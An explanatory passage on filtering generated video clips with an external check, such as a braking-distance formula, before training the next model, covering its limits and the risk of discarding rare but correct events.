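Generated clips can add information if something outside the model selects them. Suppose a video model gets the braking distance right in 20% of its clips. A program measures the distance in each clip and compares it with the braking-distance formula. The measurements are imperfect, so the program accepts 90% of the correct clips and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 clips, it accepts 18 correct ones and eight wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted clips are correct. The next model can learn from better examples than the first usually produced, and the improvement comes from the formula in the checking program. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even an imperfect check can prevent model collapse, although they tested this on matrix calculations and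 news summaries, not video.

Selection can only choose from the clips a model generates, so it can't help if none of them shows the right braking distance. The check also has to test the property that matters. The filter in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* checks for faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, so it could easily pass a clip in which a car stops 30 metres too soon. A filter can also do harm if it treats unusual events as faults. Rejecting a correctly generated skid because cars rarely move that way makes skids even rarer in the next model's training data.
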